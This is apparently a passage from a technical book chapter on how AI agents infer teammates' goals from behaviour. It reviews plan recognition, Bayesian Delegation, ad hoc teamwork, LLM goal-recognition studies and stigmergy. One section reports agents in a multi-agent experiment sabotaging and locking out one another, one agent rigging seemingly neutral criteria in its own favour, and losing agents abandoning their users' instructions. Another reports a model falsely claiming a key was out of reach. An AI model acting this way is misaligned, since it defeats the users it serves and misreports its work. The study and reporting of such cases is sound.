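
### Letting an ordinary planner do the inference

Baker's method needs the cost of every possible action, towards every goal, in every situation. Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, get by with two costs per goal. One is the cost of the cheapest plan for goal *G* that contains the observed actions *O* in order, and the other is the cost of the cheapest plan that doesn't. The difference between them determines how well the goal explains the actions:

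$$\Delta = c(G,O)-c(G,\text{not }O),\qquad P(O\mid G)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\beta\Delta}}$$

Bayes' rule then turns these values into probabilities for the goals, as before.

To find the two costs, a program adds a marker to the planning problem that becomes true once a plan has included all the observed actions in the right order. A planner then finds the lowest-cost plan that reaches *G* with the marker true and the lowest-cost plan that reaches it with the marker false. Any standard planner can do this without changes. Each possible goal requires two planning problems, so twenty goals require forty.

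Suppose each end of the corridor is ten steps away and A has stepped left once. Reaching the right task takes 12 steps with that move and 10 without it, so Δ is 2 and A had a 12% chance of making the move if its goal was the right task. Every plan for the left task includes the move, so A was certain to make it if its goal was the left task. The left task is therefore 89% likely, compared with 88% under Baker's method. After two steps left, both methods give 98%.

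An observer doesn't need to see every action to infer a goal, because a plan may contain other actions between the observed ones. Ramírez and Geffner tested this by hiding a goal and revealing only part of a plan that leads to it. In one set of problems, a hacker attacking a network has one of about 15 possible goals. Given 30% of the hacker's actions, the method ranked the true goal first, or tied for first, in all 15 problems.

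The accuracy of the inferred goal depends on how good the planner is. In a puzzle where an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words, an exact planner that saw half the actions always ranked the right word among the most likely, but took about 24 minutes per problem. A fast planner that stops at the first plan it finds took 53 seconds, but ranked the right word among the most likely only 54% of the time. In the hacker problems, the same fast planner was as accurate as the exact one when it saw half the actions, and took about 4 seconds.

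Their earlier method, in *Plan Recognition as Planning* (2009), kept only those goals for which the observed actions were part of an optimal plan. In one example, a walker crosses a grid towards one of six goals but strays a little from every shortest path. The earlier method would rule out all six goals, whereas the newer one ranks them and identifies the correct goal by the eleventh step.

The formula considers only the plan that takes the least effort with the observed action and the one that takes the least effort without it. If a goal has four plans that take equally little effort and only one contains the observed action, that action should have a 25% chance, but the formula gives it 50%. The method also requires that actions have predictable effects and that the observer knows the starting situation completely. Nobody has a description of the actions' effects and the starting situation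 for fixing bugs in an online shop, so B would have to estimate the effort by judgement.

### From a belief to a choice

B has to decide when to act on its estimate of A's goal. Suppose B wants the corridor task that A isn't heading for, and a wrong guess would waste 40 steps. If B moves after seeing one step, it is wrong 12% of the time and wastes 4.8 steps on average. If it waits for a second step, the average waste falls to 0.7 steps, plus 1 for the wait, for a total of 1.7. Waiting for a third step would bring the total to 2.1, so B should watch two steps and then go.

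In a real team, B may also want to help A. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Too many cooks*, developed a method called Bayesian Delegation for deciding between helping and doing something else. Their agents cook in a simulated kitchen modelled on the video game Overcooked. They chop tomatoes and lettuce, put them on plates and deliver the dish, and they can't send messages. Each agent does the following:

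1. It lists the subtasks that are ready to start, and every way of allocating the agents to them. With two agents and two subtasks there are four allocations, because the agents can split the subtasks in two ways or both work on either one.
2. It gives each allocation a starting probability, which is higher if the subtasks in it are quick to finish.
3. After every time step, it multiplies each allocation's probability by the chance that all the agents would have moved as they did under that allocation. These chances come from the same formula as in the corridor, with *β* = 1.3.
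4. It takes the most probable allocation and reads off its own part.
5. If it has a subtask to itself, it plans a route that allows for the others' expected movements. If it shares a subtask, it plans the moves of everyone on that subtask as if one controller directed them, and carries out its own.
6. When a subtask is finished or a new one becomes ready, it starts again from fresh probabilities.

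An agent also applies step 3 to itself, using only moves that everyone has seen and ignoring its private intentions. Agents that have seen the same moves should therefore reach roughly the same allocation.

Wang and colleagues compared this method with four simpler ones on three recipes in each of three kitchens, running each combination 20 times with a limit of 100 steps. A "shuffle" is a move that undoes the previous one, such as stepping right after stepping left.

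| Method | Steps, two agents | Subtasks completed | Shuffles | Steps, three agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | 35.3 | 98% | 1.0 | 34.5 |
| Starting probabilities never updated | 37.6 | 95% | 2.6 | 41.3 |
| All allocations equally likely at first | 50.4 | 94% | 5.3 | 56.8 |
| Agents never share a subtask | 71.6 | 61% | 13.1 | 67.2 |
| Each takes its quickest subtask, ignoring the others | 71.1 | 57% | 17.2 | 75.9 |

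Watching the teammate mattered less than one might expect. Two agents that never updated their starting probabilities about each other's goals needed only 2.3 more steps than agents that did. Most of the advantage came from a sensible first guess and from being able to work together on one subtask, as in the kitchen where a counter divides the room and agents have to pass food across it. With three agents, watching saved almost seven steps, probably because there were more ways to get in each other's way, but the third agent didn't make the team any faster.

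Bayesian Delegation also worked with partners that used other methods. Two agents that each took their quickest subtask needed 71.1 steps, but an agent of this kind paired with a Bayesian Delegation agent needed 58.9. Averaged over partners of the other four kinds, Bayesian Delegation took 48.3 steps. The version that began with equal probabilities took 48.8, a difference too small to show which is better.

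In a separate test, 45 people watched scenes from the kitchen and judged who was doing what. Bayesian Delegation matched their answers better than the four simpler methods did. Wang and colleagues had chosen *β* to fit these same judgements, which explains some of the match.

The agents have trouble recognising when their part of a shared job is over. For example, an agent that has passed the lettuce and tomato across the counter for its partner to chop has finished its part, but it doesn't move on to the next subtask. It is also unusually easy to follow what a teammate is doing in the kitchen, because every agent sees every move and the recipe lists all the subtasks.

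### When the assumptions fail

**A's goal may not be on the list.** Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the listed goals, even if A is doing something else. Suppose A has gone two steps left to fetch a tool and then paces right and left three times. B's calculation still gives the left task 98%. B can guard against this by adding a "something else" entry, under which A steps in either direction with equal probability. If that entry starts at 10%, it falls to 7% after the first two steps and rises to 49% after the pacing, which should make B hesitate.

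An observer can sometimes work out the missing goal. In another experiment by Baker and colleagues, 23 people saw a dot travel to a marked goal several times from different starting points. When it kept detouring through the same unmarked spot, they came to expect it to go there again. A model that allowed for one hidden stop anywhere in the maze matched their predictions closely (correlation 0.96), while the model with a single goal didn't match them at all (−0.03). People needed repeated trips to infer the stop, and larger detours were stronger evidence for it. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) say that a main limitation of their method is its fixed list of final goals, because the goals people pursue are practically endless.

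**The actions fit several goals.** If both tasks were at the left end of the corridor, B couldn't tell from A's steps to the left which one A wanted. The same often happens with code. If A opens payment_client.py, it may be working on the checkout bug, the refund page or the double payments. Watching A for longer won't help B until A does something that is more likely for one of these goals than for the others, such as opening the refund page. Until then, B can pick a bug that has nothing to do with payments.

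**The teammate explores or makes mistakes.** B has to assume a value for *β*, and too high a value makes it overconfident. Suppose B assumes 1 but the true value is 0.1, as it might be for an agent that opens files at random to explore. After the teammate takes two steps left, B assigns a probability of 98% to the left task when it should assign 60%.

Lowering *β* doesn't solve the whole problem, because the formula treats each mistake as an independent slip, but agents often make mistakes by consistently following a bad plan. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues study a maze in which an agent needs keys to open doors and reach one of three gems. It sets off without enough keys, notices and goes back for another one. A method based on the Baker formula kept giving a high probability to the wrong gem after the agent turned back, because it could easily treat the return trip as a series of random slips.

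One method treats the other agent as a planner that looks only a limited distance ahead, carries out that partial plan and then plans again. The observer keeps a set of guesses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan. It extends a plan only when the agent's actions have gone beyond it, and gives more weight to guesses that predicted what happened. The method can identify the goal even if the agent fails, for example by wasting its only key on the wrong door. On ten recorded paths, six of them inefficient or failed, its estimates had a correlation of 0.89 with those of eight people, compared with 0.51 for an older method.

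The new method also did reasonably well with real people, whose planning it could only approximate. When people were three quarters of the way through their paths, it ranked the right goal first 79% of the time in the maze and 73% in a block-stacking puzzle. Accuracy in the maze fell to 53% when the observed agent gave up planning much earlier than the method assumed. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) also allows for agents that pursue the wrong goal by mistake or carry out a good plan badly.

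### Two agents that both give way

So far, only B has been adjusting to A. Now suppose each plans to take whichever task the other doesn't want. Both start in the middle of the corridor and prefer the left task, so both step left. Each is now 88% sure that the other is going left, so both turn around and step right. That brings each of them back to 50%, and the cycle repeats.

Wang and colleagues saw two agents in their simulated kitchens get stuck trying to pass each other, because they kept stepping left and right in unison. Agents can also get stuck when one holds a plate, the other holds the lettuce that belongs on it, and neither puts its item down for the other to pick up. Bayesian Delegation can resolve both problems, because an agent yields as long as the other is making progress on one of the subtasks.

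Each agent estimates the whole allocation from moves that both have seen, which helps them coordinate. If A has taken two steps left and B has taken one step left, both agents calculate that "A left, B right" is 88% likely and the reverse 12%, assuming that they split the tasks. A then carries on and B turns around. If their moves have been exactly the same, the two allocations are equally likely, and the agents need chance or a convention to choose between them. When the simpler kitchen agents had no valid subtask, Wang and colleagues had them move at random, because otherwise they often blocked each other permanently.

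Partners that learn from each other over many rounds have a similar problem. Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026), in *NestRL*, point out that two partners who keep adapting to each other may swing back and forth or drift without ever settling. They cite a 2022 result by Loftin and Oliehoek that no learning algorithm can guarantee cooperation with every possible adaptive partner in repeated coordination games. The remedy that Loftin and Oliehoek suggest is to put the agents' reasoning in an order:

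1. A level-0 agent acts on the state of the kitchen and doesn't model its partner.
2. A level-1 agent trains with several level-0 agents and learns to adapt to whichever one it meets.
3. A level-2 agent trains with several level-1 agents, and learns how its own actions will change what they do.

In the test, two partners in a kitchen had to agree on one of three recipes without talking. The level-2 agents did better than earlier methods when paired with unfamiliar adaptive programs and with 25 human participants. They had learned when to wait and when to take the initiative. But each level trains only with the level below it, so the training doesn't cover a partner that reasons in the same way, such as another copy of the same language model.

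### Joining teammates nobody has met

Goal inference is part of a wider problem called *ad hoc teamwork*, in which an agent must join unfamiliar teammates and be useful straight away. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem by three assumptions. The agent has had no chance to agree on roles or signals with its teammates beforehand, it can't change how they work, and all of them share a common objective, although some may have other aims that don't conflict with it. The survey treats zero-shot coordination as the special case in which every agent gets the same reward.

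The newcomer's job is to represent what it knows about the task and possible teammates, model its current teammates, choose actions, and adapt as it learns more. The standard way to model teammates again uses Bayes' rule, but to infer each teammate's *type* instead of its goal. A type is a complete rule for choosing actions, either written by a programmer or learned from data.

In the shop, B might consider two types of bug fixer, one that works down the list from the top and one that looks for the easiest bug. Suppose each follows its habit 91% of the time and picks each of the nine other bugs 1% of the time. If A takes the top bug and it isn't the easiest, B can be 99% sure that A works from the top. B can then start from the bottom to avoid A's next choices, which it couldn't do if it had inferred only A's current goal.

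A newcomer may also have to act to find out what its partner can do. *ConventionPlay* (2026) tests agents with partners that have each learned to work with only some of the possible conventions, so the newcomer must try things out until it finds a convention that its partner supports. This probing uses up steps that the newcomer could have spent on the task.

It isn't clear how much an agent joining a new team gains by modelling its teammates. In *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), an agent that inferred its partner's strategy and adapted to it scored significantly higher than two alternatives in a study with 119 people. *JaxAHT* (2026) compared a wider range of methods on a foraging game, Overcooked and the card game Hanabi, with a controlled amount of computing for each method. No method was consistently best, and modelling the teammate helped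 mainly when teammates had distinct roles.

All of these agents were trained on the game they played. Davidson and colleagues present their maze experiments as a test of whether language models have learned ad hoc teamwork from general training, but the models in each pair could talk to each other, so the results provide little evidence about whether a model can infer a silent teammate's goal from its actions.

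## How well language models read intentions from behaviour

In the shop, agent B has no complete list of agent A's possible goals and no planner to work out how much effort each would take. It does have a language model, trained on text that includes a lot of code and many accounts of people at work. The model can judge that an agent that opens the login tests is probably fixing the login bug.

Agent B can ask the model directly what agent A is trying to do. It can also have the model supply inputs for Bayes' rule, such as A's possible goals or what A would do under each, and then calculate how likely each goal is. Or it can have the model predict A's next action and revise its belief about A's goal if A does something else.

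### Asking the model directly

Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, directly asked models to infer goals from actions in standard planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks or delivering packages by truck. Each model received a formal description of the puzzle, a list of possible goals (about 14 on average) and some of the actions from a plan, in order. It had to give each goal a probability. They compared the models with a program that works out which actions any plan for a goal must contain, then picks the goal with the largest share of those actions already done.

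An answer counted as accurate if the true goal was among those tied for first place, so a model could score well by naming many goals. Precision corrects for this by dividing the credit by the number of goals named. The table gives accuracy and then precision, in percent:

| Method | 10% of actions seen | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that counts necessary actions | 45 / 39 | 69 / 64 | 99 / 89 |
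| GPT-OSS-20B | 67 / 28 | 77 / 54 | 97 / 94 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47 / 15 | 45 / 32 | 79 / 66 |
| GPT-4o | 44 / 16 | 36 / 23 | 45 / 32 |

With little evidence, GPT-OSS was more accurate than the program only because it named about five goals at a time, compared with 1.3 for the program. When it saw the whole plan, it was as accurate as the program. GPT-4o was no more accurate after seeing the whole plan than after seeing a tenth of it, so an agent that relied on GPT-4o would gain little by watching a teammate for longer.

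Surprisingly, the small open model GPT-OSS beat GPT-5.4, probably because it reasoned more. The instructions asked for the probabilities before any explanation, but GPT-OSS wrote 7,000 to 11,000 tokens per problem and GPT-5.4 only about 1,200, so GPT-OSS probably did most of its thinking before it answered. It therefore makes sense to let the model reason first, although Gusmão and colleagues didn't test that change.

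The models' explanations were a poor guide to their estimates. GPT-4o, for example, wrote that no goal mentioned a certain block when several did. The models also attended less to goals in the middle of the list, and GPT-4o favoured the one at the top. B could ask several times, with the list in a different order each time, and average the answers.

### Letting a calculation weigh the evidence

GPT-4o's flat accuracy suggests that it had some idea of which goals were plausible but was bad at adding up evidence, which Bayes' rule does well. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) adds a language model to the kind of Bayesian calculation that Baker and colleagues used. The combination was more accurate overall than GPT-4 alone on 300 scenarios in which someone searches an apartment for objects.

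A language model can also propose the goals, so the list is no longer fixed. A later paper by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024), describes goal inference as "top-down bayesian filtering of bottom-up proposals". The observer proposes goals based on what it sees, then uses Bayes' rule to keep those that still fit as it sees more. If A opens a file that has nothing to do with the ten bugs, B's model could add "A is updating a library" to the list.

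Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals*, used a language model to predict what a partner would do under each goal. In their study from August 2026, a person and a robot arm sit on opposite sides of a small grid and take turns to place or remove nine coloured pieces. Each has a private picture of how the finished structure should look from their own side. The structure has to match both pictures and use every piece. The robot's software has five modules:

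- **Goal inference** estimates which picture the person has.
- **Planning** chooses an intermediate aim and then a move that serves it.
- **Conversation** turns the person's speech into suggestions that the planner can use, and replies.
- **Verification** is an ordinary program that checks whether a move is physically possible, for instance whether the piece would have support underneath.
- **Replanning** revises a rejected move, using the reason for the rejection.

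There are four pictures that the person might have, including one that the researchers never handed out, and each starts at 25%. The goal-inference module then works as follows:

1. For each picture, the language model lists moves that a person with that picture might plausibly make.
2. The model compares each list with the moves the person has actually made, and scores how well they agree.
3. These scores take the place of the action probabilities in Bayes' rule, and the result goes to the planning and conversation modules.

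The module ran once every two turns, so a typical trial had only two updates. On average, the probability of the true picture rose with each update.

Five graduate students each built with three versions of the robot, in random order. The versions with a language model used GPT-5.4 nano, a small model. The third version followed a policy trained on the task by reinforcement learning, with a similar policy as its partner.

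| Robot | Average steps | Trials completed | Trust afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five modules | 5.2 | 5 of 5 | 84.9 |
| Without goal inference | 6.4 | 5 of 5 | 81.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 10.2 | 1 of 5 | 57.1 |

The participants' average trust in robots before the experiment was 68.6 on the same questionnaire. Four of them gave up on the reinforcement-learning robot in frustration after 8 to 14 steps, so its figure of 10.2 steps mostly measures how long people tolerated it.

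The comparison relevant to goal inference is between the first two rows. They differ by only 1.2 steps and 3.8 points of trust, which could easily be chance with five people. The person and the robot could also talk, and the study doesn't show how much the robot learned from the person's moves and how much it was told.

The people probably did much of the coordinating too. In simulations without people, two language-model agents finished only 6 of 10 trials within the 15-step limit. They averaged 12 steps with each failure counted as 15, so their successful trials took about 10 steps, roughly twice as many as pairs with a person needed. Two reinforcement-learning policies finished every trial in 5 steps, but a policy paired with a language model never finished.

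### Actions together with a few words

A teammate may also say something that makes sense only in light of what it is doing. In *Theory of Mind in Action*, Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025) tested how well an agent called Tomcat interprets such instructions, using mazes of keys, doors and gems much like those Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used. A simulated person walks a few steps and asks for help, and Tomcat has to work out which gem the person wants and fetch the right keys. Of the 20 instructions, 8 were clear, 6 left something out and 6 were ambiguous.

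In one maze, the person heads for a blue key and asks, "Can you go get the red key?" One red key lies in the open and another is behind a blue door. Since the person is already fetching the blue key, Tomcat should bring the red key that is in the open. The person can then unlock both doors on the way to the gem. Only 56% of the human participants worked out what the person wanted.

Saad and colleagues gave one version of Tomcat the same information as the 52 participants, including two solved problems. The other version had seven worked examples of the reasoning, plus extra rules that included an instruction to infer which gem the person wanted.

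| Who interpreted the instructions | Found the right goal | Actions that were optimal | Whole plan correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, same information as people | 50% | 55% | 25% |
| GPT-4o, seven worked examples | 85% | 92.5% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1, same information as people | 60% | 73.5% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1, seven worked examples | 80% | 73.5% | 70% |
| People | 80.4% | 86.2% | 71.2% |

Without worked examples, people found the right goal 80% of the time and the models 50 to 60%. With the examples, GPT-4o scored 5 points higher than people did without them, a difference of one scenario, while the smaller model Gemma-3-27B reached only 30%. Saad and colleagues conclude that the better versions perform comparably to people, but this holds only when the models get examples that people didn't have.

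These models are now old, but the effect of the examples is still useful to builders. GPT-4o could often make the inference when given worked examples, and a few are easy to include in the instructions (such as "A has opened the payment client and then the refund tests, so it is probably working on the refund bug").

### Mistaking a conflicting instruction for hostility

In Tomcat's mazes, the agent knows that the person wants help. Agents are much worse at reading each other's intentions when they don't know why somebody is getting in their way. The clearest case is Anthropic's experiment in which three copies of a model had to port one program to different languages. Anthropic ran it 120 times with each model, for up to four hours each time.

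Every model soon assumed that somebody was deliberately obstructing its work. The agents undid each other's changes, stopped each other's programs and locked each other out. Some runs ended when one agent won by force or when all but one gave up. In the rest, the agents either agreed on a truce or never settled the conflict. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or stayed unsettled, while nearly all Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce.

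The agents that made peace had realised that the others were following conflicting instructions. They left notes explaining what they had been asked to do, apologised, cleaned up and asked a person to step in. But in some of the Mythos runs counted as truces, one agent had first locked the others out and then let them back in. Anthropic found that the ability to make peace didn't simply grow with other abilities. More capable models can also do harm faster.

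Goal inference explains why the misreading is so easy. Suppose two customers' agents share the shop's configuration file. Agent A is instructed to set the payment timeout to 30 seconds, and agent B to 60. A sets it to 30, later finds it at 60, changes it back and finds 60 again. A saboteur would do this, but so would an honest agent instructed to set the timeout to 60. If A thought both explanations equally likely at the start, it should still think so after the tenth correction.

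Asking a question can help A tell an honest agent from a saboteur. A could leave a note in the file: "I was told to set this to 30. Were you told something else?" If an honest agent would answer 80% of the time and a saboteur 10%, an answer raises the probability that the other agent is honest from 50% to 89%. If A locks the other agent out instead, either kind will probably resist, so A learns nothing about which one it is.

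Anthropic suspects that how a run ends depends on whether the model considers how the others see the situation and will react, and on whether it stops and defers to a person when its instructions turn out to be ambiguous. A truce between agents isn't always what their users would want. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to decide which language should win. In one, the Rust agent looked for criteria that seemed neutral but would favour Rust. The losers then dropped their own users' instructions.

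Agents can misread each other without any sabotage. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) describes two agents playing a 30-round prisoner's dilemma without messages. In this game, each player gains by defecting in any one round, but both do better if both cooperate. Each agent copied the other's last move, and they fell out of step, with one returning to cooperation just as the other retaliated. By round 20, each had decided that the other was "unlikely to return to a cooperative strategy", and both defected to the end. In a game with messages, the agents also slipped into defection, but then told each other that they wanted to cooperate and mostly did so from then on. These two games were chosen as illustrations, so they don't show how common either outcome is.

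### Predicting a teammate and correcting the prediction

An agent can recover from a wrong first reading if it checks that reading against what its teammate does next. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *ProAgent*, built an early language-model agent around this idea. ProAgent plays a two-player version of Overcooked about making onion soup, and it sends no messages. It repeats the following loop:

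1. A program describes the kitchen in words.
2. The language model analyses the scene, states what it thinks the teammate intends, and chooses a task for itself, such as fetching an onion.
3. A checking step tests whether the task is possible. If it isn't, the model works out why and plans again.
4. An ordinary program turns the task into moves.
5. Once the teammate has acted, ProAgent compares the action with its prediction. If they differ, it either replaces the prediction in its memory with what really happened or marks it as wrong.

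In one kitchen, ProAgent scored 204 points with all its reasoning steps, 184 when it didn't state its teammate's intention, and 100 when it also skipped analysing the scene before choosing a task. A soup is worth 20 points, so stating the teammate's intention added one soup and analysing the scene added about four.

*LLM-Coordination* (Agashe, Fan and colleagues, October 2023) found the same order of difficulty. It took 66 situations from four cooperative games and posed three multiple-choice questions about each, covering the surroundings, the partner's intentions or needs, and the best next action. GPT-4-turbo, the best model, answered over 80% of the questions about the surroundings correctly. Most models did worse on the questions about the partner. No model reached 40% on the next action, and some did worse than guessing.

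Agashe and colleagues also had the models play Hanabi, a card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and have to work out what their partner's hints mean. GPT-4-turbo scored 13.3 out of 25, while specially trained agents scored about 24. Its score fell to 10.3 when the researchers removed a step in which it interpreted its partner's last move before choosing its own. Scores from models of that age are a poor guide to current ones, but later work has found the same difficulty in using an understanding of a partner to choose an action.

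Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, directly measured how well agents infer a partner's intentions from its behaviour. They compared ProAgent with their own BayesBeliefAgent in Overcooked, with unfamiliar partners that preferred certain jobs and switched between them. BayesBeliefAgent keeps a probability for each job its partner might be doing and updates it from the partner's moves using Bayes' rule, without a language model.

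It also watches for contradictions. If the partner does something unlikely under the estimate held until then, the program interrupts the agent's current task and asks the language model to choose again. It does this only if the estimate was confident and had been stable, and if it hasn't just interrupted the agent already. The table shows the results in the most open kitchen:

| Measure | ProAgent | BayesBeliefAgent |
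|---|---|---|
| Partner's job identified correctly | 78% | 79% |
| Unsuitable task despite a correct estimate | 41% | 20% |
| Suitable task within three steps of a contradiction | 39% | 66% |
| Both players doing the same job | 30% | 15% |

ProAgent and BayesBeliefAgent understood their partners equally well, but BayesBeliefAgent acted on that understanding much more reliably. Goel and colleagues define the second row of the table in two ways. If it is a share of the decisions with a correct estimate, ProAgent both read its partner correctly and chose a suitable task in 46% of decisions, and BayesBeliefAgent did so in 63%. If it is a share of all decisions, the figures are 37% and 59%.

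The comparison may be a little unfair to ProAgent. Goel and colleagues describe it as having no way to revise its beliefs during play, although Zhang and colleagues built a correction step into it. In a kitchen where neither player could do anything without the other, the new agent chose unsuitable tasks almost as often as ProAgent, and both agents delivered almost no food. Replacing GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.2 didn't consistently help either agent.

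Interrupting an agent at the right moment also reduces replanning. In one setting, BayesBeliefAgent replanned twice per game. Other agents needed 43 to 169 new plans for about the same score when they replanned every ten steps, after certain events or on a second model's advice. In the shop, the program that runs B could store B's estimate that A is working on the checkout bug and interrupt B when A uploads changes to the refund page. This would be more reliable than only adding a line about those changes to B's context. In most of the settings Goel and colleagues tried, agents that were only interrupted scored higher than agents that were only given the estimate in their prompt, although scores varied a lot between games.

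### From a correct answer to the right action

Researchers call the ability to predict or describe what others think *literal* theory of mind, and the ability to act on that knowledge *functional* theory of mind. *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* (2024) argues that the usual benchmarks test only the literal kind because they assume that anyone who can answer questions about what others think will also act on the answers. People mostly do, but the paper gives simple cases in which prominent open models answered well and then failed to adapt their behaviour.

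Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EnactToM*, scored both abilities on the same tasks. Agents in a simulated house each know different things, can enter only some rooms and can send few messages. At the end, each agent answers questions about what a partner knows. The researchers kept a task only if agents could solve it once everyone knew all the secrets, so failures shouldn't come from clumsiness with objects. The table shows the average share of tasks completed and of belief questions answered correctly:

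| Model | Standard tasks: completed | Standard: answered | Hard tasks: completed | Hard: answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |

Juneja and colleagues emphasise that all seven models they tested scored 0.0% on the hard tasks while answering 45.0% of the questions. A task counts towards the 0.0% score only if the agents solve it in all three attempts, so the averages in the table are a fairer comparison. The gap on hard tasks is still very large, partly because the researchers generated those tasks mainly from examples that current models had failed.

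The two Gemini models did better at the standard tasks than at the questions, so neither a right nor a wrong answer shows how well an agent will act. The researchers read a sample of failures and attributed 93% of them to coordination mistakes, such as withholding information, ignoring what a partner couldn't do or wasting the few messages available.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists three possible reasons for the gap. The model may lack the ability, it may have the ability but not use it unprompted, or it may represent what others think without using this to choose its actions. Tomcat gives some support to the second, since worked examples raised GPT-4o from 50% to 85%. Models may also use the ability only when a situation resembles a familiar test. Given a story that looks like the classic puzzle about someone with a false belief, they sometimes assume the belief is false even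 when it is true.

DeepSeek-R1's results in the same study look more like a failure to act on the goals it identified. The examples raised its share of correctly identified goals from 60% to 80%, but its share of optimal actions stayed at 73.5%. When the person asked for "a red key" and needed two, it fetched the nearer one and wrongly claimed that the other was out of reach.

Lombardi and Lenci (2025), in *Doing Things with Words*, found a similar failure in GPT-4o-mini, an older, small model. In one scene, one person asks another to open a window, not knowing that its handle is broken. The listener knows this and should say so. The model often failed to choose the action that followed from what each person believed. Anthropic thinks its own much newer models still lack "a disposition to act on that knowledge without prompting".

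A builder who wants to know whether an agent will adapt to a teammate should test what the agent does. One way is to pair it with a scripted teammate that switches tasks halfway through, and to log the agent's estimate of the teammate's goal next to the agent's next action. If the estimate is wrong, the agent needs better evidence or a better way of weighing it. If the estimate is right but the agent keeps doing the same task as its teammate, it needs an interruption.

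## Leaving traces and acting in ways that are easy to read

So far, agent B has had to figure out what agent A is trying to do without A's help. A can make this easier even if it cannot send B a message. It can leave signs of its work where B will find them, and it can choose actions that fit its own goal and no other.

### Coordination through traces

Termites build mounds several metres high without a plan or a leader. Each termite drops its grain of soil where grains have already piled up, so the growing pile attracts more soil. In 1959, the French entomologist Pierre-Paul Grassé proposed the term *stigmergy* for this kind of coordination. *Stigmergy as a Universal Coordination Mechanism I* (Heylighen, 2016) describes how work leaves a trace in the environment, and the trace prompts more work by the same agent or another.

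*Ledger-State Stigmergy* (2026) lists Heylighen's four components of stigmergy: an agent, a medium, a trace, and a rule that links traces to later actions. In the shop, the medium could be the code repository and the trace a half-finished fix that A has uploaded. The rule could be "if someone has already started on a bug, pick another". A builder has to write this rule into the agents' instructions, whereas termites are born with theirs.

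A trace can be the work itself or a marker that an agent leaves on purpose, such as a comment in the code, an entry on a task board or one of the lock files in Carlini's compiler project. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists shared documents, code repositories, annotations and task queues as media that language-model agents can use to leave traces.

An agent can leave a trace without knowing who will read it, but another agent has to look at the trace to use it. In *Stigmergy*, Heylighen tells a joke about two city workers in a park, one digging holes and the other filling them in. They explain that the man who plants the trees didn't come that day. The second worker could have avoided the pointless work by checking each hole for a tree before filling it.

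An agent's finished work shows what it has done more clearly than what it will do next. Agent A can show its plans by first writing an outline of a file that names every function and lists its inputs but leaves the bodies empty. Agent B can then see which functions are unfinished and write code that calls them.

### Four agents and one shared store

*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents use each other's traces when nobody has told them that other agents exist. Four agents each got a short arithmetic task and access to a store where they could save values under names and look them up later. The instructions presented the store as part of each agent's own workspace, but all four shared it.

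Two of the agents had tasks they could solve alone. The other two each held half of one calculation. In one run, agent 0 had to add up the digits of 861298 and agent 2 those of 659838, and both had to report the product of the two sums. Neither had the other's number. With the model GPT-6 Astra, the run went like this:

1. All four agents listed the contents of the store and found it empty.
2. Each saved its own result. Agent 0 saved 34 as `C_B` and agent 2 saved 39 as `C_A`, the names that their tasks used for the two sums.
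3. Agents 0 and 2 listed the store again and saw each other's entries.
4. Each read the missing sum.
5. Both listed the store once more and then submitted 34 × 39, or 1,326.

A second researcher rebuilt the experiment from a written description without seeing the original system. The table gives GPT-6 Astra's results in both versions, with 50 runs per set-up in each. "Joint success" means that the two agents that each held half of a calculation both submitted the right answer.

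| Set-up | Runs where an agent read another's entry | Runs with joint success |
|---|---|---|
| Shared store | 50 and 50 | 49 and 47 |
| Same instructions, but a private store for each agent | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Shared store, without "check your workspace again" | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| Shared store that already held both sums | – | 50 and 50 |

Making the store private removed only the sharing, and no run succeeded without it. The third row is more surprising, because the instruction it removes, "check your workspace again before submitting", doesn't sound like a request to collaborate. All the agents with half a calculation looked at the store in their first step, when it was still empty, and their partners usually saved something one step later. With the instruction, 99 and 97 of the 100 agents looked again after that, and without it none did. Agents without the instruction also saved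 less, with at least one of the pair writing to the store in 28 and 23 of the 50 runs instead of all of them.

Other models mostly failed to write to the store. In the original version of the main study, agents with half a calculation wrote to it in only 9 of 50 Claude Sonnet 5 runs and none of 100 Gemini 3.7 Flash runs. Agents read each other's entries in 2 of the Sonnet 5 runs and none of the Gemini runs. When the store already held both sums, Sonnet 5 succeeded in 48 of 50 runs and Gemini in all 50, so both models could use traces that were already there. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 left traces in every valid run.

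A builder can draw three practical rules from this.

In the original version, without the instruction to check again, 29 GPT-6 Astra agents had a partner that saved its sum, but 16 of them submitted their answers before the partner saved it. Agent A should save an intermediate result as soon as it has one.

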